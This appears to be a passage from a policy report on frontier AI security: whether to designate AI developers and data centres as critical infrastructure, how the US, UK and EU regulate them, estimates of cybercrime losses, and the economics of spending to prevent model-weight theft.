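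Even the Task Force's target date may be too late for its own scenario. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. It also quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation by itself. If either forecast is right, the models could exist before the facilities are ready. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late, though she thought it could still succeed and would at least make attacks much more expensive.

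Each developer would decide when to switch, and the first to do so would slow its research while its competitors did not. Nevo leaves open whether the government should eventually require the change, reward it or let the companies decide.

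## Should frontier AI be designated critical infrastructure?

A government that wanted more say over developers' security could start by designating frontier AI as critical infrastructure, as dams, nuclear plants and hospitals already are. The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, none of them specifically for AI. Each sector has a federal lead agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates them.

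### The legal tests

Congress wrote the usual definition of critical infrastructure in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001. It covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that, under this definition, an asset's importance depends on the consequences of losing it.

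An attack that shut down a model many hospitals relied on might meet the statutory definition. Theft of model weights fits the definition poorly because the original model keeps working. The thief could use the copy to do great harm, but the definition concerns harm from losing the original. RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft, the danger the statute covers least clearly.

After Congress ordered a review of the list of sectors, CISA proposed four criteria for adding new ones. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) paraphrased them in *The Invisible Backbone*, a detailed case for designation published in August 2026. The table gives a judgement of how well AI developers and their data centres meet each criterion.

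| CISA's criterion | AI developers | Their data centres |
|---|---|---|
| The sector's assets serve a common function | Met. A few companies train and supply general-purpose models | Partly met. Many sites also run ordinary cloud services |
| Disruption would be debilitating | Not yet shown for any one developer | More plausible, since one site can support many services |
| Existing rules and bodies do not manage the risks well enough | Largely met at federal level | Partly met. Several agencies share responsibility |
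| The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation offers | Plausible, if the lead agency has the staff | Plausible, especially for links to power and water |

The second criterion is the hardest for developers to meet. A short outage at one company is unlikely to debilitate a country as long as customers can switch to a competitor's model. Switching would be much harder if an attack disabled data centres that several companies rent.

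ARI's definition of the sector includes developers, data centres, the companies that design and manufacture AI chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that a disruption would be debilitating, but harder to show that the sector's members have a common function. A chip factory and a research laboratory need different protection and already deal with different regulators.

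### Dependence on AI and danger to developers

Supporters of designation often combine two claims that don't depend on each other. The first is that banks, hospitals and power companies now rely on AI, so an outage would hurt the public. The second is that AI developers need protection because thieves and saboteurs have so much to gain from attacking them.

Plenty of evidence shows that vital services use AI. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. In *Securing the Stack* (2026), the American Security Project, a think tank that also wants designation, counts more than 440 government uses in which AI output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects. It reports that 60% of critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI.

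These figures measure use, but an organisation depends on AI only if it can't do the work acceptably without it. Much of this AI is also unrelated to frontier developers. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and energy companies have long used machine learning to analyse grid data. Those programs would keep running if OpenAI or Anthropic went offline.

But dependence on AI is probably growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer people able to step in when a system fails (*Load-Bearing*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). They point out that a failed model at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

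The government has been slow to measure this. In 2024 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the template DHS had given lead agencies for assessing AI risks in their sectors. For example, the template did not fully cover how to judge how likely a risk is.

Protecting the public from an outage also takes different measures from protecting a developer from theft. For an outage, a hospital needs a second supplier or a way to work by hand, and a cloud company needs spare data centres. To prevent theft, a developer needs to keep fewer copies of its weights, tightly limit outgoing data and vet staff carefully. A training cluster may hold a company's most valuable model without serving any hospitals, so rules written only to keep vital services running could overlook it.

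Both claims apply when someone tampers with a model. Many organisations build on the same few models, which NIST calls an "algorithmic monoculture", so a change at one developer could harm customers in every sector. ARI describes a near miss from July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error.

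An AI data centre can also endanger services that don't use AI. The American Security Project warns that attackers could manipulate job scheduling to make a single site's power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the local grid. Some data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from the Eastern and Texas grids, and grid operators have changed how they model and monitor these sites. This is a good argument for regulating the control systems of very large data centres, whatever their customers use them for.

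### What designation would bring

ARI argues that private companies can protect their own networks but lack the resources and reach to defend a whole sector against states. It wants the President to designate AI in a national security memorandum. The main effects would be:

- **A lead agency.** One agency would coordinate the government's work with the industry and build up expertise in AI risks.
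- **Information sharing.** Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and, where the law allows, share the results with companies.
- **Asset mapping.** The government would identify the companies and sites whose failure would do the most damage, and give them priority.
- **Standards.** The lead agency would work with companies on security standards for the whole chain from chips to finished services.

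Companies in designated sectors can also get security software, current threat intelligence and help responding to incidents, often for free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

Asset mapping has a poor record. The Congressional Research Service reports that DHS's national list grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks. Congress ordered reforms, and a later list of the most critical assets had 1,404 entries by May 2021, but CISA and others told GAO that the results were of little use. Frontier AI should be easier to map because so few companies train the strongest models, though defining the sector as broadly as ARI does would reduce that advantage.

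DHS also disrupted information sharing in March 2025 by abolishing the framework under which industry councils had met federal officials in private for almost 20 years. It announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee welcomes the addition of cross-sector councils, which could take up AI threats. But the new charter leaves out the liability protections that companies had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. An AI developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to share little about breaches of its systems.

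### What designation would not do by itself

Designation would not by itself require a developer to improve its security. The Congressional Research Service describes the critical infrastructure system as voluntary partnerships whose results often depend on whether private owners are willing and able to take part. Some sectors have strict rules, but those come from separate laws.

Supporters of designation differ slightly on where the authority to set security requirements would come from. The American Security Project says that the 2024 memorandum on which the present system is based gives lead agencies authority to set minimum requirements. ARI asks the President for a designation and also asks Congress to authorize the government to set security baselines. ARI's approach is legally safer, because a company could challenge a requirement that had no clear basis in statute.

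ARI says designation would bring AI companies under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, but even the duty to report incidents under that law is unsettled. DHS proposed a rule to implement it in April 2024. Almost two years later, a Federal Register notice invited the public to meetings about narrowing the rule's scope and burden, and the Federal Register (2026) announced further meetings in May.

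Staff vetting would need its own rule too. American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. A memorandum could direct an agency to address this, but it would not answer the legal questions about vetting that the SL5 Task Force left open.

### Do existing sectors already cover AI?

Data centres already fall partly under the information technology and communications sectors, among others. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that frontier models would eventually be covered, either through a new sector or through existing ones. Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors, and so could add a handful of frontier developers without waiting for the White House to create a new sector.

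The US government has also declined to add sectors before. In 2024 the Biden administration considered adding space systems and the bioeconomy to the list of critical infrastructure sectors but added neither. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough.

ARI replies that AI differs from both. It says other agencies already regulated space systems, whereas no federal body has comparable authority over AI. It adds that AI faces unusual threats, such as poisoned training data, stolen weights and flaws that spread from one model to everything built on it. The point about authority is persuasive. But ARI also stresses that AI runs through every other sector, and officials gave a similar reason for not making space a separate sector.

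CISA seems to be moving away from organising its work by sector. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was starting to focus on the specific systems adversaries are most likely to attack, which he called "crown jewels", according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. In March, CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* reported his view that working relationships should matter more than formal lead-agency titles.

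Designating specific assets would suit frontier AI fairly well. The government could list particular training clusters, the secure enclaves that hold model weights, and release systems, and leave out thousands of ordinary data centres. The American Security Project objects that shared responsibility produces inconsistent rules and leaves no agency in charge when someone attacks a data centre. Even a short list of protected sites would therefore need one lead agency.

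### Could CISA do the job?

ARI wants CISA to lead. Jessica Maksimov, a co-author of its report, told CyberScoop that the agency has the right legal mission, already manages eight sectors and has experience with threats that cross between them. Maksimov thinks the lead agency has to be able to coordinate all the others because AI affects finance, energy and government services at once.

CISA has become much weaker since the start of 2025. It has lost about a third of its staff, and the administration's latest budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration also forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. In testimony to a House subcommittee in April, Montgomery (2026) also blamed Congress, where unrelated partisan fights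 had blocked cybersecurity legislation.

The agency has since begun to rebuild. In the spring it told employees that it planned to hire more than 300 people. In October it set out a year-long review of its services, which DiMolfetta (2026) described in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. Meanwhile, it has scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, as McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*. The President nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer, to lead the agency, and a Senate hearing was scheduled for 19 November. Sabin (2026) described a wider leadership vacuum in federal cybersecurity that month in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*.

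CISA has also been missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA still has some role in AI policy, since the Brennan Center lists it with the Treasury and the NSA as jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. But Hayden predicts that agencies will fight over who should lead on AI security, with the Commerce and Treasury departments as strong competitors.

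The American Security Project proposes giving CISA more money and staff along with the new sector, which would meet the objection if Congress agreed. If the President designated AI first and the resources never came, companies would have an official partner with too few people to help them, and the public might wrongly assume that the problem was being handled. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, warned that saying AI should function like the other sectors would settle little, because the existing 16 are "all over the place".

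### Would designation widen surveillance of critics?

Another objection concerns the information that companies and police would exchange. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026), published in the progressive magazine the American Prospect, Boguslaw wrote that designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI. Boguslaw attributes this view to unnamed sources and describes the campaign for designation as an effort by AI industry groups.

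Some monitoring already takes place. Boguslaw (2026) reported in August that private intelligence companies were selling threat reports about opponents of data centres, and that one company had sent a product offering to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* reported in May that federal agencies were classing some outspoken critics of technology as potential security threats.

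Supporters can point to violence such as the April firebombing in San Francisco. American Security Project says that protesters and anti-AI groups have also attacked equipment outside data centres with homemade explosives. ARI's report deals mainly with foreign adversaries, cyberattacks and supply chains. It also calls for enforceable security standards, which suggests that its aim is not only to help companies watch their critics.

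That is a better response to the charge about motive than to the worry about effects. Monitoring began without a designation, so refusing one would not end it. But a designation would give companies a regular, official channel for reporting people to the government, and they would have an incentive to describe opposition as a threat. CyberScoop reported that important ANCHOR-CI meetings will be exempt from public transparency laws. Journalists can still request records under the Freedom of Information Act. A memorandum could reduce the risk by letting companies share only evidence of intrusions, sabotage or planned violence, and by excluding lawful protest.

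### Where the American debate stands

By early December 2026 the President had not designated AI as critical infrastructure. The administration has instead set up other ways for AI developers and essential services to work together. S&P Global reported that an executive order of 2 June created a central point for infrastructure operators, federal agencies and AI companies to fix software flaws together before attackers use them. The White House calls the programme Gold Eagle. In July it announced that it would formally bring AI developers and essential services together to share information about flaws that advanced models find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

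The government also plans an information-sharing centre for AI security, which would be the first such centre devoted to a technology rather than a sector. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan had no timeline. Starks (2026) reported in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged chief executives in September to monitor the AI agents working in critical infrastructure.

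Most of this work helps other companies defend themselves with AI or against it, and much less of it is about protecting developers' own weights and control systems. Kolasky and Hayden both expect the government to eventually treat frontier developers as critical infrastructure, but neither gave a date.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, its first addition to the list since 2015. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats and promised operators priority access to help from security agencies during an incident. The designation covers the buildings and the data services in them, so an AI developer does not qualify just by training a frontier model.

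The British designation provided for coordination but, as in the United States, did not create binding security duties. The government proposed those separately in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, which would regulate data centres above a certain size.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 lists cloud companies and data centre providers among the sectors of high criticality. They must manage their security risks, give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. National regulators can inspect and fine them. However, the directive's definition of a data centre service excludes centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own data centre may therefore face fewer duties under NIS2 than a company that rents out the same machines.

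The EU's AI Act closes part of that gap. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement is based on the risks the model poses, and applies even if no hospital or power company depends on it. European law thus protects vital services and powerful models separately, a distinction that a single US critical infrastructure sector for AI might blur.

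### Duties that need no designation

Developers already have some security duties in the United States, mostly under state law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Europe, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

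| Rules | Main duties that bear on security |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers how the company secures unreleased weights. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
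| EU code of practice | State which attackers the company's security should stop. Report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, within five days |

The reporting rules also define incidents differently. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept quiet about it, the developer would probably not have to report the theft. The EU code covers theft itself, so a developer that follows it would have to tell regulators even if nobody had yet misused the model.

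None of these rules sets a minimum on RAND's scale. A company could comply with a law that requires only publication by accurately describing mediocre security. Illinois goes further by requiring an outside auditor to examine the company's compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers.

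Federal guidance is more technical but only advisory. It includes NIST's draft on AI data centres and guidance that CISA and the NSA issued in October 2026. A government can make such advice binding on its own suppliers by writing it into contracts. For example, commercial clouds that host federal AI systems must meet the physical security requirements of the FedRAMP programme. American Security Project points out that most critical infrastructure operators are private and outside that programme. The government would also have little influence over a model that a developer uses only internally.

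### What makes security rules obeyed

Older industries show how much security depends on enforcement. An American nuclear power plant can't operate without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission describes the kind of attack a plant must be able to repel, and a mock attack force tests the guards at least once every three years. A plant that fails has to fix the weakness, and the commission can order it to shut down.

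The chemical industry had a lighter system from 2007. DHS sorted high-risk sites into tiers, approved their security plans and inspected them. This let a small plant take different precautions from a large one. But the programme relied on a temporary law, and when Congress let it expire in July 2023, DHS lost its power to inspect the sites and enforce their plans.

Health care shows what can happen when security rules are flexible and inspectors usually arrive after a breach. Federal law requires health companies to assess their risks and take reasonable precautions. Change Healthcare, a medical claims processor, was already subject to security rules, and its sector was already designated critical infrastructure, when criminals broke in in February 2024. They used stolen credentials to log in through a remote access service that did not require a second proof of identity. They took data on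 about 190 million people, and the shutdown disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country.

Nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI, because one failure could do great harm and only a few sites need close supervision. A similar system for AI would specify the kind of attacker a developer must withstand, send independent teams to test its defences, and let a regulator stop training or block a release if those defences fail. Nuclear designs change slowly, but an AI regulator would have to update its tests several times a year and would need staff who could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

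## How large are the losses from accidents, hacking and misuse?

How strict security rules should be depends partly on how much damage they would prevent. Nobody has a complete count of what hacking, online fraud and computer failures cost. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, describe how an ideal estimate of the criminal part would work. It would add up three terms for every type of crime:

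D = Σ (c × n × v)

Here D is the total damage, c is the average cost of an incident, n is the number of people or organisations that could be victims, and v is the share of them that a crime affects in a year. Census data and business registers give n fairly accurately. Estimates of c and v are much less certain, because victims misjudge their costs and most never report the crime.

### Complaints, surveys, claims and national estimates

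Victims reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up 85% of that total, mostly through schemes that persuade people to send money, such as fake investments. Data breaches, ransomware and the three other crime types that the FBI groups as cyber threats accounted for about 2.5%.

The ransomware figure is especially low. The FBI recorded $32 million in losses from 3,611 complaints in 2025, or about $9,000 each. This total normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no loss. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, put the cost of the 2024 attack on that company at about $3 billion, nearly a hundred times the FBI's 2025 ransomware total.

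Surveys of companies include more of these costs. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), IBM's yearly study put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million in 2026, based on interviews covering 602 breached organisations in 16 countries. The organisations are not a random sample, and the estimate depends heavily on how well their staff can estimate lost business. Past editions also excluded the very largest breaches from the main average. Adding one loss the size of Change Healthcare's to the 2026 sample would double the average to about $10 million.

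Insurers check losses before they pay, so their figures are better verified. The American insurer Coalition reported an average loss of $292,000 for ransomware claims in 2024. Most of its customers are smaller businesses, which partly explains why its figure differs from IBM's. Claims data exclude uninsured victims and losses above a policy's limit. Some large claims end in court. Merck's insurers refused to cover $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack because they considered it an act of war, and the last of them settled only in 2024.

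Governments have tried to estimate the cost to whole economies. Britain's estimate, published in 2025, was £14.7 billion a year, about 0.5% of national income. In 2018 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity had cost the United States $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, or 0.3 to 0.6% of national income. The council based its estimate partly on how far companies' share prices fell after news of an attack. These falls reflect investors' expectations of lost business, but share prices also move for other reasons.

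### Are losses rising, or only reports of them?

The table compares the FBI's totals with IBM's averages, which Infosecurity Europe's *Why data breaches are costing organisations more than ever* lists by year. Each IBM report mostly covers the previous year. The 2026 edition, for example, covers breaches from March 2025 to February 2026.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Complaints | Loss per complaint | IBM's average breach |
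|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 847,000 | $8,100 | $4.24 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 801,000 | $12,900 | $4.35 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 880,000 | $14,200 | $4.45 million |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 860,000 | $19,300 | $4.88 million |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 1,009,000 | $20,700 | $4.44 million |
| 2026 | Not yet published | Not yet published | | $4.99 million |

The losses reported to the FBI tripled from 2021 to 2025. Inflation and the growth in complaints explain little of the rise, since US consumer prices rose by about a fifth over those four years and complaints by only 19%. In 2024 losses grew by a third even though complaints fell, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025).

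The average loss could also have risen because people who lose large sums have become more likely to report them to the FBI. The FBI's data can't distinguish that from a real increase. But reporting habits would have had to change a great deal in four years to explain most of a threefold rise, so fraud losses have probably grown substantially.

IBM's estimate of the average cost of a breach rose by 18% in five years, roughly in line with US inflation, so a typical company breach seems to cost about as much in real terms as it did in 2021. The estimate doesn't measure whether breaches have become more common, because IBM interviews only organisations that have had one.

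Victim surveys avoid some of the reporting problem by asking a large sample of people whether a crime has affected them. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) drew on several such surveys and found that about half of all property crime, by number and by value, was now online. The researchers had guessed as much in 2012. In their summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, they wrote that the overall pattern of cybercrime had stayed much the same since then, despite the spread of smartphones and cloud services.

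### Where the trillions come from

Security companies and journalists often repeat a much larger number, that cybercrime costs the world more than $10 trillion a year. This comes from a misreading of a 2014 report by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey. According to the Forum's summary, *Increased Cyber Security Can Save Global Economy Trillions* (2014), new technologies could create $9.6 trillion to $21.6 trillion in value. If attackers outpaced defenders, however, governments and companies might respond with rules that slowed innovation, at a cost of about $3 trillion by 2020. The $3 trillion was therefore the total value, over several years, of inventions that might arrive late.

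The $3 trillion figure changed meaning in January 2016, when Microsoft's *The Emerging Era of Cyber Defense and Cybercrime* (2016) cited the Forum as its source but called it the "economic cost of cybercrime". By August, the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures was treating it as the cost for 2015 alone and predicting $6 trillion by 2021 (Paganini, 2016, *Global cost of cybercrime will grow from $3 trillion in 2015*).

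*Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* (Warner, 2021) traced this history and found that the firm had justified the increase partly by citing the growing number of internet users. Warner also pointed out that the firm's own 2021 forecast for ransomware, which it called a top concern, was $20 billion. More than 99% of the $6 trillion would therefore have to come from other sources.

Cybersecurity Ventures' *Global Cybercrime Damage Cost Predictions in USD, 2025 to 2031* (2025) predicts that cybercrime will cost $10.5 trillion worldwide in 2025 and $12.2 trillion in 2031. In August 2026, Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) confirmed that the firm had been "compounding upward" from the original $3 trillion. The total is supposed to include stolen money, fraud, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, repairs, fines and damage to reputations. Lukosiute and colleagues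 reviewed 27 estimates and listed the 2024 version of the firm's forecast among those with no published method.

Another widely cited total, $1.5 trillion from 2018, includes $800 billion in revenue from illegal online markets and $500 billion for corporate espionage, according to the forum post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*. Much of the $800 billion comes from trade that most people wouldn't call cybercrime.

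Lukosiute and colleagues used victim surveys to make their own estimate of about $500 billion a year. Individuals lose roughly $200 billion, businesses lose another $200 billion including repairs, and extra spending on defence adds $100 billion. The 90% interval is wide, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, because the individual losses come from an American survey and the business losses from a British one, both scaled up to the world.

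They also made an estimate from the FBI's 2024 total of $16.6 billion. If victims report a tenth of their losses, and losses elsewhere are proportional to national income, the world total is $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, or about $630 billion. If victims report 90%, it is only $70 billion. *Net Losses*, an older report by the Washington think tank CSIS with the security company McAfee, put the total at more than $400 billion a year.

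These totals are far below $10.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues left out stolen intellectual property, interrupted business and harm to national security, so the full cost must be higher than their estimate. But the omitted costs would have to be about twenty times the measured ones to make up the difference, and nobody has published evidence that they are that large.

### The most expensive events

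NotPetya is one of the most costly cyberattacks on record. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid had no way to recover their files. It spread from Ukraine to multinational companies such as Merck and the shipping line Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

An accident in July 2024 cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, according to an estimate by Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud failures. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent its customers a faulty configuration file. The file made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of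 flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of the $5.4 billion. That figure leaves out losses at smaller companies and in other countries.

In August 2025 a cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit body that assesses such events, put the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers whose own computers still worked.

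| Event | Cause | Estimated loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | State attack | $10 billion | Damage worldwide |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransomware | $3 billion | The owner's costs |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | $5.4 billion | The largest US companies, except Microsoft |
| Bybit, 2025 | Theft by North Korea | $1.5 billion | Stolen cryptocurrency |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Criminal attack | £1.9 billion | The British economy |

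It is too early to rank the events of 2026 by cost. The estimates in the table are also not strictly comparable. For example, UnitedHealth's figure leaves out losses at hospitals and pharmacies, and crime statistics would omit the CrowdStrike failure because it was not a crime.

Lukosiute and colleagues note that cybercrime costs at least ten times as much each year as any single incident has, so most of the world's losses come from many smaller crimes. An individual company, however, may lose little for years and then lose billions in one event. The loss from the Change Healthcare attack equals more than 10,000 ransomware claims at Coalition's average, so a company that based its expectations on typical claims would badly underestimate the risk.

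The CrowdStrike failure is the most relevant of these events to AI data centres, because their control systems also reach thousands of machines at once. A mistake could therefore do as much damage as an attack. Testing each update on a few machines first would protect against both.

### How much of the loss is due to AI?

In 2025, the FBI began counting complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of that year's total losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of this. Losses from AI-related complaints about data breaches and malware came to less than $6 million, and 16 complaints about ransomware reported no loss.

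The true share could be higher or lower. Victims may not realise that a voice on the telephone was synthetic, and people whose files are encrypted usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI to write the program. But a complaint gets the label if it mentions AI at all, and many of the scams would have gone ahead without AI.

IBM's estimate is much higher. *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that the proportion of malicious breaches that were AI-enabled had risen by 56% in a year, and that these breaches cost an average of $6 million. Most involved deepfake impersonation or malware made with AI. The average cost was $1 million higher than for breaches overall, but the difference isn't necessarily due to AI, because the overall average includes accidental breaches, and attackers may use AI more often against large companies, which lose more in any breach.

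Even a large effect of AI might not be detectable in worldwide totals. If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, a 20% increase caused by AI would add $100 billion, which is too small to detect when Lukosiute and colleagues' interval is $900 billion wide. They suggest looking for more direct signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, or changes in the number of people that fraud operations employ. AI also helps defenders, and none of these measures shows the losses it has prevented.

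Lists of AI incidents are even harder to convert into financial losses. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. It used a public database that relies mainly on news reports, so the count rises when journalists become more interested in AI. An entry might be anything from a chatbot's false statement to a fraud worth millions. Incidents that companies keep quiet, possibly including the theft of a model, don't appear.

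In November 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within days, grounding aircraft for hours. Many people suspected AI, but the US government said there was "zero" indication that the failures were connected or deliberately caused, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). A separate cyberattack hit an unclassified CIA system around the same time.

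AI may still have contributed indirectly. As AI tools find more flaws, organisations hurry to install fixes, and hurried fixes can break systems. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching, while Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outage. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, called the absence of an attack "the scary part". One confirmed case is thin evidence for a general trend. If there is one, statistics on AI-enabled crime will not include the losses, because they come from defensive patching.

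### What a stolen or sabotaged frontier model might cost

These figures are most useful for estimating the cost of an interruption. If a saboteur forced a developer to repeat six weeks of training on 100,000 accelerators, the wasted computing would cost about $200 million, assuming $2 an hour for each accelerator. The delay could cost the developer even more if a competitor released a better model first. A long failure of a model that many companies use would resemble the CrowdStrike outage, with customers bearing most of the loss.

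Losses from theft are much harder to estimate. No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, and IBM's average of about $5 million mostly reflects breaches of ordinary company data. Training cost is also a poor guide, because the developer keeps the model and loses only part of its lead. Lukosiute and colleagues left stolen intellectual property out of their total for similar reasons. Even a victim that discovers a theft may not learn exactly what the thief took or how they will use it.

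If a model is stolen, other people could lose far more than its developer. If criminals used it to increase cybercrime by 2% for a year, the damage would be about $10 billion, as much as NotPetya caused. The damage would be spread over so many victims that nobody could trace it to the theft. The increase would probably be smaller if an open model were nearly as good as the stolen one.

A hostile state could do much more harm by using the model in a war, as could an attacker using a weapon that the model helped to design. We can't infer an upper limit on that harm from loss statistics, because nothing like it happened in the years they cover. An estimate has to start from what the model can do and what the thief could do without it.

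## How much should be spent on protection, on what, and by whom?

Even a rough estimate of a loss can help a company decide how much to spend on preventing it. In 2002 Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed what has become the standard model. A company chooses its extra spending on security, z, to make this total as small as possible:

S(z) × L + z

Here L is the loss from a breach, and S(z) is the chance of a breach after spending z. With no extra spending, the chance is v, so the expected loss is v × L. Gordon and Loeb assumed that more spending always reduces the risk, but that each dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The company should therefore stop when the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

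### The 37% rule

For the two families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best z never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra protection. The number comes from a defence in which every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that S(z) = v × e^(−kz). The best spending is then

z = ln(k × v × L) / k

This equals ln(x)/x of the expected loss, where x = k × v × L. That share is never larger than 1/e, or about 37%. The mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge later extended this limit to any defence in which each further dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the one before, or a smaller percentage (Ebel and Mitra, 2022, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*).

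The 37% is a ceiling, and the best amount to spend is often far below it. If protection is expensive enough compared with the expected loss, the best choice under the model is to spend nothing more.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance this year that someone will steal its best model, and that spending reduces the chance according to

S(z) = v / (az + 1)

with a equal to one per $10 million. The first $10 million then halves the risk, and $90 million cuts it to a tenth. The best spending is

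z = (√(v × a × L) − 1) / a

If the theft would cost the developer $10 billion, v × a × L is 50. Its square root is about 7.07, so the developer should spend 6.07 times $10 million, or about $61 million. But a stolen model could also harm people with no connection to the developer. If the loss to society as a whole, including the developer, is $100 billion, the best amount to spend rises to about $214 million.

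| | Counting only the developer's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss without extra protection | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 37% ceiling | $184 million | $1.84 billion |
| Best extra spending | $61 million | $214 million |
| Chance of theft afterwards | 0.71% | 0.22% |

A profit-seeking developer has no reason to spend the other $153 million, even though spending it would reduce society's expected loss by about $480 million and leave society better off overall. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an external cost. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes an extension of the 37% rule under which external costs justify extra spending of at most 37% of the expected external loss.

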